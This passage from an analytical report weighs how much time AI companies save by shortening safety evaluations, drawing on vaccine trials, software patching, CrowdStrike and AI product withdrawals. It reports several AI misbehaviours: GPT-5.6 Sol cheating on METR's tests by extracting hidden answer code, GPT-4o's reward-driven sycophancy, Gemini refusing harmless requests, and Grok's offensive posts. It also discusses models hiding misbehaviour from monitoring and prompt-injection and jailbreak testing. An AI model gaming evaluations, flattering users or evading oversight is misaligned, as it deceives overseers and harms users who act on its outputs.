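By contrast, the developers of the COVID-19 vaccines saved years without leaving out the main trials. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteers in March 2020 and began its final trial, with about 30,000 people, in July. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December. Developers prepared or started each phase of testing before finishing the previous one, and they made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. They risked having to throw those doses away, though governments paid for much of the financial risk. They still waited for the results of the final trial before general use.

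In Ford and Sterman's simulation of chip projects, overlapping work let more errors through because people checked less carefully. The vaccine developers kept a large separate test at the end, which would have exposed a vaccine that did not work. They postponed some of the checking, since the FDA asked for a median of two months of follow-up before emergency use and longer follow-up continued afterwards. The pandemic also shortened the trials, because a vaccine trial has to wait for enough volunteers to fall ill, and infections were common.

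A withdrawal or restriction after release is not in itself a sign that the developer skipped a test. In April 2021 US regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses, and a year later they restricted its use. At that rate, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would have about 0.02 cases on average, so running it more slowly would almost certainly not have revealed the problem.

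### What carries over to general AI models

General AI models such as those behind ChatGPT reach so many people that rare faults can appear soon after release, as the clotting cases did. The medical evidence is a good guide to that pattern but not to the size of the effects, because the drug studies examine a regulator that hurried its review of finished trials, while an AI developer usually runs its own tests and judges the results itself. In the device data, the closest match to a general AI model is software without hardware, which was seldom recalled.

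Researchers cannot simply repeat the studies on general AI models, because these models have no recall register and there is no agreed count of releases. Five withdrawals would be a rate of 10% if researchers counted 50 named models, but 1% if they also counted every update, for a total of 500 releases. The number of withdrawals is uncertain too, since a developer can repair a hosted model without announcing it. Lee and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem and left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

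Researchers would also need to know how much testing each model received. They would need about 140 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Carpenter's corrected one (15% against 5%). For now, the evidence on general AI models has to come from individual withdrawals, which can show that a skipped test led to lost time in a particular case but not how often that happens.

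## How long safety evaluation takes and how AI companies have shortened it

Skipping an evaluation saves at most the time it would have added to the schedule. Published figures for frontier models range from three working days to six months, but they come from different people and often measure different things.

### Reported testing periods

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. That story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3, a later model.

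System cards and outside evaluators give other figures. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists them. Claude compiled the list, and miclchen published it after some spot checks and corrections. It covers only releases for which someone disclosed how long testing took, so it may not be typical of the industry. The testers listed include METR, a research group that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

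Most of the table below comes from that list. The GPT-5.6 figure is from OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and the Claude Mythos 5.1 entry is from Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026).

| Model and release | Reported testing period | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | Anonymous report |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About a week for catastrophic risks | Anonymous report |
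| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About ten weeks of outside red teaming before release | Company (dates in the system card) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 days (METR) | Outside evaluator |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About a week (METR) | Outside evaluator |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days (METR) | Company |
| o3, April 2025 | Days | Anonymous report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Three weeks (METR); 15 days in the system card | Outside evaluator; company |
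| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks (METR) | Outside evaluator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 days or less (UK AISI) | Company |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks (METR) | Outside evaluator |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days (UK AISI) | Company |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days (UK AISI); one week (CAISI) | Company |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days (SecureBio) | Company |
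| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | "Multiple weeks" of attacking and strengthening safeguards | Company |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | None (UK AISI) | Anonymous report |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Up to three weeks (SecureBio) | Outside evaluator |

The two figures for GPT-4o's testing time can both be right. OpenAI began giving outside red teamers snapshots of the model in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its release on 13 May, while the one week reported by the Washington Post covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. The figures for o3 also differ: METR worked on it for three weeks, while other testers complained of having days.

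METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6 and, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times, no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. METR did test Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. Since 2024, most of the documented periods have been between one and three weeks, with no steady trend, so the claim that testing has shrunk from months to days depends heavily on using GPT-4 as the starting point.

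### What outside evaluators can do in the time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) classifies an evaluation of one to three weeks as short. According to the paper, evaluators can run public benchmarks and try basic prompting and red teaming in that time, but this often reveals only obvious weaknesses. Evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software for the model to work with, or repeat a test that failed.

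Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most types of serious risk. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest to this. METR received access to the model four weeks before its release and spent three weeks evaluating it, but did not assess its alignment or potential for misuse.

A short deadline can also keep an evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Apollo decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

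But more time doesn't solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, such as by extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours, with an upper bound of 11,400, if those attempts were left out. METR considered none of these numbers robust, and running the same tests for another week would not have settled how to count the cheating.

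METR also wanted to know whether future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from OpenAI's monitoring. It concluded that evaluators cannot find this out through ordinary pre-release testing, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that better access can sometimes make up for a lack of time. For example, an evaluator who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word needs fewer samples to get a reliable result.

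Someone then has to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. Under one of its criteria, a report should state how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release. The paper treats a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management, and cites the newspaper stories from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that this has happened.

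For some releases, published dates show roughly how close to release the outside testing ran. METR finished testing o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before its release, and shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 ended about four days before release. The companies may have had their own results earlier, but they had little time to fix a serious fault that only the outside testers had found.

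### Missing and late system cards

Some companies have released a model before publishing any account of its tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published the model card, Google's version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental and said it had already tested the model.

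Neither company said it had skipped tests to save time. If Google's model card was the last unfinished task, releasing the model without it saved up to three weeks. Writing these documents can be a lot of work. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*. But a company can write most of a system card while testing continues, and McCaslin and colleagues offer a three-page template to reduce the work.

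Companies' safety policies often leave room for such choices. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. This vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments, so a company could probably cut an evaluation short without clearly breaking its policy.

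### Which checks delay a release

Even a long evaluation may not delay a release much, because some of it can run alongside other work. Suppose a test of the finished model takes 14 days, and the company needs 10 days anyway to prepare servers, documents and customer support. If both start at the same time, skipping the test saves only 4 days.

Testing an early snapshot, as METR did with GPT-4.5, can avoid delaying the release, but the finished model may behave differently. The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI technical employee called testing snapshots bad practice, while OpenAI said its test snapshots were nearly identical to the final models.

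A developer can probably move capability tests earlier with less risk than tests of refusals or of the finished safeguards. If an early snapshot of a model can already help with a dangerous biology task, further training is unlikely to remove that knowledge. But refusals can change quickly, as SecureBio found when OpenAI supplied a new variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Safety checks can also delay development. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI paused internal work that used the model without the required safeguards until those safeguards were in place. Skipping the tests before launch would not have avoided that delay.

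Building safeguards can take much longer than testing. About two months passed between Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and its general release of Claude Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, on 9 June. The equivalent period for OpenAI's Astra was shorter. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for hacking. It released the model 27 days later. Both companies did other work in these periods, and OpenAI had begun strengthening its controls before August, so the periods only roughly indicate how long the safeguards took.

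Later models can reuse some of this work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The first model to reach a new level of danger may therefore need months of safeguard work, while the next may mainly need a check that the existing safeguards are still effective.

The time saved by skipping a test depends on what the test would have found. If a one-week test would have found nothing, skipping it saves at most a week. If it would have shown that the model needs two months of work on new safeguards, skipping it saves more than two months. A company is therefore most tempted to skip a test when it suspects that the model is dangerous, which is also when a release is most likely to go wrong.

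### Whether faster testing can be better testing

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A shorter test could be better if software tries thousands of attacks in the time a person takes to try a few.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, or about three days on 10,000 of them running in parallel. OpenAI says the automation let it explore far more kinds of attack than human testers could and shortened the time between finding a weakness and fixing it.

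Results for the next model support this. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23%, about 18 times the failure rate. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker and tested it with the same family of attackers, which probably inflated its score. But Astra also did better in a separate jailbreak test against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training.

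Automation helps less when evaluators don't yet know what to look for. Some of GPT-4's dangers took two months to surface, according to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, another summary of the Financial Times story. That account is second-hand and gives no details, but it fits Apollo's experience of needing time to develop experiments rather than to run them. OpenAI still uses human experts because they may try kinds of misuse that its automated systems don't test for.

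A company may also drop slow tests rather than speed them up. A developer can retrain a model on specialised data, such as biology texts, and test it again to learn what a determined attacker could do with it. This requires custom datasets and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only for older, less capable models, despite an earlier commitment to such testing. No standard requires such retraining, and OpenAI said it follows best practices and documents them openly.

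Even when automation works well, people still have to read and judge the results. If an evaluation takes six days to run tests and four days to interpret them, making the tests run ten times faster cuts the total from 10 days to 4.6, and no further speedup of the tests can bring it below 4. If the company allows only three days, it must cut the interpretation short. The best evidence for faster testing therefore concerns known kinds of attack, where a company can repeat the test on every new version. It doesn't justify a shorter evaluation of a new kind of capability.

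### What a week is worth

How much a week's delay matters depends partly on how soon the next model arrives. OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and, after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The gaps were 69 and 75 days, or about ten weeks each. If a model's successor arrives on a fixed date, a one-week delay shortens the model's time as the company's newest by about a tenth, and a three-week evaluation shortens it by almost a third.

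Delaying a release loses a company less revenue than the length of the delay suggests, because customers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would bring in $50 million a week more than the old one, a week's delay costs $50 million, even if the company's total sales are many times higher.

Anthropic released models even more often. After Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, it published system cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by 9 June, or about one a month. At that pace, an evaluator who spent the EU's 20 business days on each model would finish one at about the time the next came out. A company could keep up only by running evaluations in parallel or reusing results from similar models.

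A delay hurts a company more if it loses first place as a result. Fear of falling behind is a plausible motive for shortening evaluation, and the Financial Times' sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. But a new release doesn't necessarily take the lead. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models (quoted in Willison, 2026). That was the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Claude Fable 5.1. Astra also trailed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

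Astra never led that index, so another week of testing could not have shortened its time at the top. The delay might still have mattered to programmers, because Astra scored 2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the coding index and matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. The value of releasing a week earlier therefore varies between customers as well as between models.

### Government access before release

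A company can't always save time by cutting its own tests, because a government may also want to examine the model. In the United States, government testing was voluntary for years. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others submitted models to CAISI, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that called for a more formal, voluntary framework giving the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before developers released them to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The loudest objection to the draft was that it would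 slow American companies in their race with China, according to Lawfare.

Thirty days is about as long as the EU's 20 business days, and longer than any outside evaluation in the table from 2025 or 2026. Because the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, the general public could wait longer. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the wait.

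GPT-5.6 was an early test of how voluntary the system would be. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks, but it objected to making such a process the long-term default. The wider release followed in July, so the limited stage lasted at most about five weeks.

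The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had in effect made approval compulsory before release, citing the limits on GPT-5.6 and the government's earlier removal of Claude Fable 5 from public use. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies could still formally refuse a review, but after June they had reason to doubt that refusing would get a model to market sooner. Because the rules were unpublished, it was also hard for outsiders to predict how long a review would take.

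A government review can reduce the time a company saves by skipping its own tests. If the review takes 30 days and the company can run a three-week evaluation during it, the evaluation doesn't delay the release unless it finds a fault that can't be fixed before the review ends. OpenAI used the limited release of GPT-5.6 this way, continuing its own tests before the wider public had access.

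## What changes when a product can be updated or rolled back after release

When its compressors failed, General Electric had to repair more than a million refrigerators in customers' homes. A hosted AI model runs on the company's own servers, so one correction there reaches every user. If the correction isn't ready, the company can often restore the earlier version within a day.

Finding a fault late does much less harm when a company can update or roll back the product. In the two-stage example, repairs after release kept the product off the market for 40 days. If the company could have restored an earlier version, customers would have missed only the new features during that time. A company's first product has no earlier version, so a serious fault in it can still leave customers with nothing.

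Releasing a product also reveals faults too rare for tests to find, as it did with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. If an AI model has a fault that appears in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of showing it, but the fault would appear about 100 times in 100 million real conversations.

### A model of releasing early and patching later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. The product has more bugs if the firm releases it sooner. The key assumption is that a patch costs the same however many customers receive it, because sending it to one more customer costs almost nothing.

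Because the cost of a patch is fixed, whether releasing early is worthwhile depends on the size of the market. In a simplified version of the argument, let *N* be the number of customers, *b* the firm's gain per customer from an early release, *h* its loss per customer from bugs until the patch arrives, and *F* the cost of the patch. Releasing early is worthwhile if *N*(*b* − *h*) is greater than *F*. For a physical product, the firm instead pays a repair cost *r* for each unit, so releasing early is worthwhile only if *b* − *h* − *r* is greater than zero, regardless of the number of customers.

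Suppose a firm gains $3 per customer by releasing early and loses $1 per customer to bugs. The table compares a patch that costs $1 million in total with a repair that costs $5 per unit.

| Customers | Net gain from early release, software | Net gain from early release, physical product |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −$0.8 million | −$0.3 million |
| 500,000 | $0 | −$1.5 million |
| 10 million | $19 million | −$30 million |

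Unlike a refrigerator maker, a software firm with a large market therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early. But a bigger market favors early release only if the gain per customer exceeds the loss from the bugs. If the bugs lost the firm $4 per customer, early release would be a mistake however large the market.

Arora and his colleagues also find that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A monopolist keeps its price high and so sells to fewer people than would be ideal. With fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of a patch, it gains less from releasing early.

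In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competing firm to the model and found that the firm offering customers greater value always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the firm spends more on patching it. Frontier AI looks more like this competitive market than a monopoly, since several companies release new models every few months. The model would therefore predict early releases followed by a lot of repair, although it can't show that any particular company behaves this way.

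As the researchers summarise it, the model judges what is "best for society" by weighing the firm's costs against the software's value to its customers, without counting harm to anyone else. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet, whose bugs mostly hurt the person using it. But when an AI model helps a customer attack someone else's computers, the harm falls on others, and the customer may still be satisfied with the product. If the 10 million customers in the example each did an average of $3 of harm to outsiders before the patch arrived, early release would still earn the firm $19 million, but outsiders would lose $30 million.

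*Patching the Cloud* (2015) extends this kind of model to hosted software. Because the vendor runs the program, it bears a larger share of the costs of defects than a vendor whose customers install the software on their own machines. An AI company pays when a faulty model overloads its servers or ties up its engineers, but it may pay nothing for harm to outsiders unless a court or regulator makes it.

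### Faster releases at Firefox

Until March 2011, Mozilla left about a year between major versions of its Firefox web browser. It then began releasing a new version every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. Mozilla argued that small, frequent releases would improve quality as well as speed.

In *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (2015), Khomh, Adams and colleagues compared crash reports and bugs from 25 versions released on the old schedule and 11 released on the new, rapid-release schedule. They found no significant difference in bugs reported per day after release or in crashes per day. But the newer versions crashed sooner after a user opened them, typically after 6 minutes instead of 11. Under the new schedule, developers fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them and left more of the hard ones for later versions.

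The schedule may not have caused the earlier crashes. The researchers sent their results to six Mozilla employees, and two replied. One pointed out that Mozilla had begun several other large projects at about the same time, including efforts to reduce memory use and crashes. The other suspected that merging many separate lines of work into one program had caused the trouble. The researchers also had only 11 rapid versions to study, so they could have missed a real difference in the number of bugs.

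The new schedule also did not always get finished fixes to users sooner. In *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle*, da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) found that rapid releases prioritized problems that developers had solved during the current cycle, while traditional releases prioritized the backlog. They concluded that faster releases may not reliably deliver fixes quickly.

Mozilla still tested each version for six weeks in each of three channels, so a version took at least 18 weeks to reach the public. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, reports that about 100,000 people used the first channel, 1 million the second and 10 million the third, before a version went to more than 100 million. Mozilla could release every six weeks because several versions were moving through the channels at once. The Firefox studies are therefore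 evidence about smaller releases and overlapping tests, not about skipping tests.

Frequent releases can make it easier to hold something back. Mozilla switched off features that needed more work and held them for the next version, which was six weeks away instead of the year it might have been on the old schedule. AI companies are in a similar position. By the end of April 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, so an improvement that missed one update would probably not have waited long for the next.

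### How often software updates fail

*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report by Google's research group DORA, draws on nearly 5,000 responses to a survey of software teams. About 38% of respondents said more than 16% of their changes degraded the service and needed a fix or rollback. About 47% said more than 16% of their releases in the past six months were unplanned and addressed a bug that users had run into.

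About 57% of respondents said they usually restored service within a day, including 21% who did it within an hour, but about 15% needed more than a week. These are people's own estimates and cover every kind of software, so we can't use them to predict how long an AI company would need. They do show that not every software team can count on an easy rollback.

DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because the best teams in its survey, nearly 40% of the sample, are good at both. Those teams may have better engineers or simpler products, so their results don't prove that another team could go faster without more failures. But the pattern fits Eisenhardt and Tabrizi's study of computer projects, in which the faster teams tested more.

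Teams that use AI to write software provide a more direct test of "sell first, fix later." In DORA's survey, greater use of AI was associated with more frequent releases and more failures. DORA also checked whether heavy use of AI weakened the link between failed releases and bad results, such as poor product performance and burnout, and found no evidence that it did. The results therefore don't support the argument that failures matter less if a team can also fix them faster.

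Later reports also suggest that a company that plans to fix problems after release has to pay for the ability to do so. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) counts unstable releases as a cost, because engineers repairing them can't build anything new. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that AI-driven changes break more often and take longer to fix, although CircleCI sells software-testing tools and so has an interest in the finding. When the number of monthly code changes at the music service Spotify more than doubled with AI, the company changed its testing and rollback capacity in response, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

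### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a small file with instructions for its software to recognise a new kind of attack. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It required 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, it read memory it should not have. Because the software ran at the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

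CrowdStrike checked the file with an automated tool before release, but a bug in the tool let the file through. According to CrowdStrike's review of the incident, the company also relied on tests it had run months earlier and on the success of previous files of the same type. It did not release the file in stages. Customers could choose to delay new versions of the program itself until others had tried them, but CrowdStrike sent files like this one to everyone at once.

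The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to download the correction. Staff had to restart them by hand in recovery mode and delete the file. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company would probably have noticed within minutes. Waiting an hour before sending it to the rest would have prevented nearly all the damage. Speed mattered because customers stay exposed to a new attack until the file arrives, but that hardly justified skipping the hour's wait. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files.

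A company can usually still replace a hosted AI model that has a fault. CrowdStrike could also update its product centrally, but the product ran on other people's machines, and the fault stopped those machines from receiving a fix.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI tested its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on a small group before releasing it, but the results were misleading. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. It didn't announce the update because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle. It monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended.

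Late Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

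This also explains why the trial looked good. OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users, and the trial measured user satisfaction. A crash like CrowdStrike's would have shown up in any small trial, but flattery raised the score. Running the same trial with more users or for another week might only have made OpenAI more confident.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not asked its expert testers to look for it, so the doubts it overrode were vague. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before launch.

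OpenAI began rolling the update back about three days after its full rollout. A week after the rollout, the company was still working out what had gone wrong. If it had listened to its testers and held the update back, customers would have missed a few days of a version that it soon removed. The early release therefore gained almost nothing in time to lasting availability for the update. But ChatGPT stayed on sale throughout, with an older model that customers already knew, so OpenAI lost far less time on the market than a manufacturer does in a recall.

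### Why retraining is not like patching

The GPT-4o update shows one difference between AI models and ordinary software. Programmers patch a program by changing particular lines of code. The patch can break something else, as Mozilla's engineers found when they merged their work, but the programmers can see what they altered. Training changes a vast number of values inside a model, and nobody can tell from those values how the model's behavior will change. A developer that trains a model to flatter less might also make it less willing to reassure a frightened user.

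OpenAI develops many small adjustments separately, tests each one and then combines them. Ten adjustments can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more. A company can't test them all, so it has to test the final version as a whole. Even an update to an existing model may therefore need its own evaluation. For example, OpenAI published a separate safety report when it updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

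In the terms of "Sell First, Fix Later", this testing raises the fixed cost of a patch. That cost doesn't grow with the number of users, so a company with a very large market can still afford it. The delay is more serious, because users live with the fault while the company retrains and tests the model. The new version may also have a fault of its own, which the company could miss if it skipped testing again.

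This makes the quicker remedies valuable. OpenAI could change the system prompt in one night, and going back to the earlier version was fairly safe because millions of people had already used it. A developer can also add a classifier to block a certain kind of request, though it may block some harmless ones too. None of these remedies repairs the model, and a rollback fails if the earlier version has the same fault, such as vulnerability to a newly discovered jailbreak.

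### Harm that comes before the rollback

At the time of the GPT-4o update, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a fault lasting a few days could affect a great many of them. Restoring the old model stopped the flattery. It did nothing for anyone who had already acted on bad advice, for example by quitting a job or stopping a medicine. (Families later sued OpenAI over harm they attributed to GPT-4o.)

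The amount of harm a fault does before it is rolled back depends mainly on how soon someone notices it. Suppose a fault harms ten people a day and the rollback takes one day. The fault harms 40 people if the company notices it after three days, and 610 if the company notices it after 60. In the 60-day case, cutting the rollback to one hour would spare only about ten people.

OpenAI noticed within days because many users disliked the flattery and complained. Someone who gets a model to help with a cyberattack has no reason to complain and may try to keep the method secret. Even one success could do great damage. Real use is therefore a poor substitute for tests for serious harm, although it can expose an irritating habit better than any test.

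AI agents add a further problem because they act on other systems. If an agent deletes a customer's files or sends a confidential email, the developer can restore the previous model but may not be able to recover the files, and cannot make the email's contents confidential again.

### Open weights

A developer can't roll back an open-weights model, because anyone can download and run the published files and the developer can't take back the copies. It can publish a better version, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep using it. The developer also loses most of its other remedies, since it can't change the system prompt on someone else's computer, block requests there with a classifier, or search the records for abuse. A user with enough skill can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

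On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had planned to release it the following week. Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and didn't know how long that would take. His reason was that nobody can pull weights back once they are out.

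OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. Before the release, it retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in its Preparedness Framework. A few months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had run this slow kind of test only on older, less capable models.

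OpenAI had to decide whether to delay the release for testing before it knew the results. The tests found no danger that stopped the release, so in hindsight it could have released the models three weeks sooner. It might have released a hosted model first and kept the old version ready, but once open weights were out, it could have done nothing useful about a bad result.

Time to lasting availability also has a weakness as a measure when a model's weights are open. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight version, so it stays available from the day of its release, however dangerous it turns out to be. By this measure, skipping a test that would delay the release always saves time, and the only reason to run the test is the harm it might prevent.

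## AI releases that were withdrawn or restricted after launch

Developers have withdrawn several hosted AI products after launch, usually by choice. An early case was Galactica, a language model for scientific writing that Meta put online on 15 November 2022. Users quickly got it to produce convincing nonsense, including fake papers under the names of real scientists. Meta took down the public demo two days after launch and never restored it, but researchers could keep using the model because Meta had also published the weights.

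Most later withdrawals were temporary. In some, the developer had left out an obvious test, but Anthropic had tested Claude Fable 5 extensively before its suspension in June 2026, the largest of these withdrawals.

### Gemini's images of people

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot on 1 February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing pictures in which Gemini had drawn German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people. On 22 February, Google stopped it from drawing people.

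Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing.

A tester with a short list of historical prompts could probably have found the fault in an afternoon. Google withdrew the feature after 21 days. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in late February that he expected it back within weeks, but Google began restoring it only on 28 August, 188 days after the withdrawal, with a new image model and for paying customers first.

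Testing before launch might not have saved those 188 days. If the repair needed six months, a test would have moved the delay to before the launch, and users would have had lasting access to the feature at about the same time. Skipping the test would then have gained Google three weeks of use but caused a public embarrassment. But the wait was probably longer than the repair required, because the scandal gave Google reason to be more careful than it would have been about a fault that only its own testers had seen.

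### Microsoft's Recall feature

Recall is a Windows feature that frequently saves pictures of the screen so users can search their past activity. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to ship it on new computers on 18 June. Security researchers who tried it early found that it kept the text from these pictures in a database that other software on the computer could read. An attacker with access to the computer could have copied months of a user's private messages.

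On 7 June Microsoft said it would leave Recall off unless the user chose to turn it on, and would encrypt the database. Six days later it postponed the feature. Microsoft had planned to release Recall without first giving it to Windows Insiders, the volunteers who normally try unfinished versions of Windows. It began giving it to them in November and released Recall generally on 25 April 2025, 311 days after the planned date.

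Microsoft postponed Recall before its general release, so the whole delay counts towards time to market. The case closely matches the PDMA Handbook's warning that a company may have to go back and complete a step it skipped. Microsoft spent five months rebuilding the feature's security, then tested it with Windows Insiders for about five months. It might have needed some of the rebuilding time no matter how early it had found the problem.

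### Grok's posts and images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the behaviour to a change in the code around the bot rather than to the language model. For 16 hours, the bot had followed old instructions that encouraged it to offend people and imitate the tone of the posts it was answering.

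xAI switched off the bot's text replies, removed the instructions and apologised on 12 July. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. The episode hardly interrupted the business. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

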